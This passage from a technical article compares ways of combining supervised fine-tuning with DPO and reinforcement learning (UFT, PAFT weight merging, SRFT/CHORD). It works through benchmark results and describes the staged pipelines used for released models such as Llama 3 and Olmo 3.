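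The staged baseline works with Qwen, and UFT's lead on the two chat tests shrinks to 0.10 and 0.04 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that staging harms larger models less. UFT still led by 0.7 points on the old leaderboard and 1.3 on the new one. Nearly all of the lead on the new leaderboard comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. UFT scored 64.05 on IFEval and the staged model scored 57.33. UFT did worse than the staged model on two of the other five tasks.

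The gain may not have come from sharing a reward. UFT trains on both datasets together, but it also replaces the SFT loss on demonstrations, and the new loss helps by itself. When trained on the demonstrations alone, Mistral averaged 64.25 on the old leaderboard with UFT's loss and 63.17 with SFT. Adding the rated responses raised the average only to 64.34. Training with UFT's loss on the demonstrations first and then on the ratings would have separated the effects of the two changes.

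Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of demonstration data from 16,000 to 260,000 examples while keeping the 20,000 ratings. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56.69 to 50.17. The MT-Bench score varied between 6.25 and 6.83 with no clear trend. If both datasets were evidence about one reward, sixteen times as many demonstrations should have improved the estimate, or at least not made it worse. The assumption that every demonstration deserves the top score may explain the drop, since UltraChat's answers come from a model and some of them must contain errors.

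### Training apart and merging the weights

*PAFT* (Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains two copies of the same base model separately, one with SFT and one with DPO. Each copy learns a small set of changes to the weights, and PAFT then combines the two sets. A penalty during SFT keeps over 90% of that copy's changes close to zero, so that they interfere less with the DPO copy's changes. PAFT uses neither a shared reward nor a mixed loss, though it is often grouped with the joint methods.

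The table below shows average scores on the old leaderboard after training on UltraChat and UltraFeedback. For PAFT, it uses the best of five merging methods.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 60.65 | 62.51 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.47 | 58.77 |
| SFT with the penalty, then DPO | 63.87 | 58.93 |
| PAFT | 65.24 | 66.30 |

The staged baseline is again poor on Llama, where DPO made the SFT model almost four points worse. The Mistral baseline doesn't have this problem, and PAFT beats it by 1.4 points when both use the penalty. All five merging methods beat it, so PAFT's advantage doesn't depend on choosing the best one. Merging was riskier without the penalty, with two of the five methods scoring below 59.

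This result bears on the choice between multiplying and averaging the evidence. When the changes to the weights are small, adding them approximately adds their effects on the log-probabilities. The merged policy is then close to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{SFT}}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

where r is the reward implied by the preferences. That is the target of the sequential pipeline, which multiplies the two sources of evidence. To this approximation, PAFT and staged training aim at the same policy, and PAFT gets a better model anyway. Its advantage must then come from the route the training takes through the weights. The same could be true of part of the gain from joint training, in which case a better-regularised second stage would recover it without any change to the objective.

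### When a program supplies the reward

Demonstrations can still help when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Methods from 2025 such as SRFT and CHORD combine SFT with reinforcement learning on checked answers. In its simplest form the joint objective is

$$\max_\pi\ w\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{demo}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]$$

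Here the reward r is fixed, usually at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The demonstrations affect only the policy, so this is necessarily a mixed loss.

Most of the statistical case for AIHF doesn't apply in this setting. The checker has no sampling noise for demonstrations to average out, and its reward has no gaps caused by unconnected pairs. The ratio |D|/|P| also gives no information about the weight w, because the reward isn't estimated from a dataset.

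The forgetting argument still applies, because it concerns two objectives that share parameters. Demonstrations also show the policy solutions it would hardly ever find, a role they don't have in preference learning. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, sixteen attempts will all fail 98% of the time, and a method such as RLOO will then have no differences in reward to learn from. The SFT term raises the probability of a correct solution even if the model has never produced one.

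Once the model does solve the problem, the same term becomes mildly unhelpful. Suppose π0 considers two correct solutions equally likely, but demonstrators always write the first. Reinforcement learning alone leaves them at 50–50. With w and β both at 0.1, the joint objective moves the split to about 78–22, although the second solution is just as correct. A developer who cares only about right answers should therefore reduce w as the model improves, but under the shared-reward interpretation w would stay the same throughout training.

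### What developers of released models do

Training in stages is still the norm. In October 2026 Zeng and colleagues, who favour joint estimation, wrote that alignment usually consists of SFT followed by RLHF. Fernando and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3 as models trained with SFT and then DPO. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

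Meta nevertheless used a mixed loss in the second stage of training Llama 3. Its developers combined the DPO loss with an SFT term on the preferred responses, weighted at 0.2. Their stated reasons were to keep the format of the answers stable and to stop the probability of preferred responses from falling. Liu and colleagues observed this fall in probability with plain DPO. Neither reason involves learning a reward from demonstrations.

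Developers also have practical reasons to keep the stages separate. Hong and colleagues note that preference methods, with or without reinforcement learning, have generally needed to start from an SFT model to converge well. Pentyala and colleagues acknowledge that if a merged model fails on some requests after release, fine-tuning it directly may make it forget what it learned earlier, and the alternative is to train a new SFT model and merge again. In a staged pipeline, a developer can rerun the last stage from a saved checkpoint.
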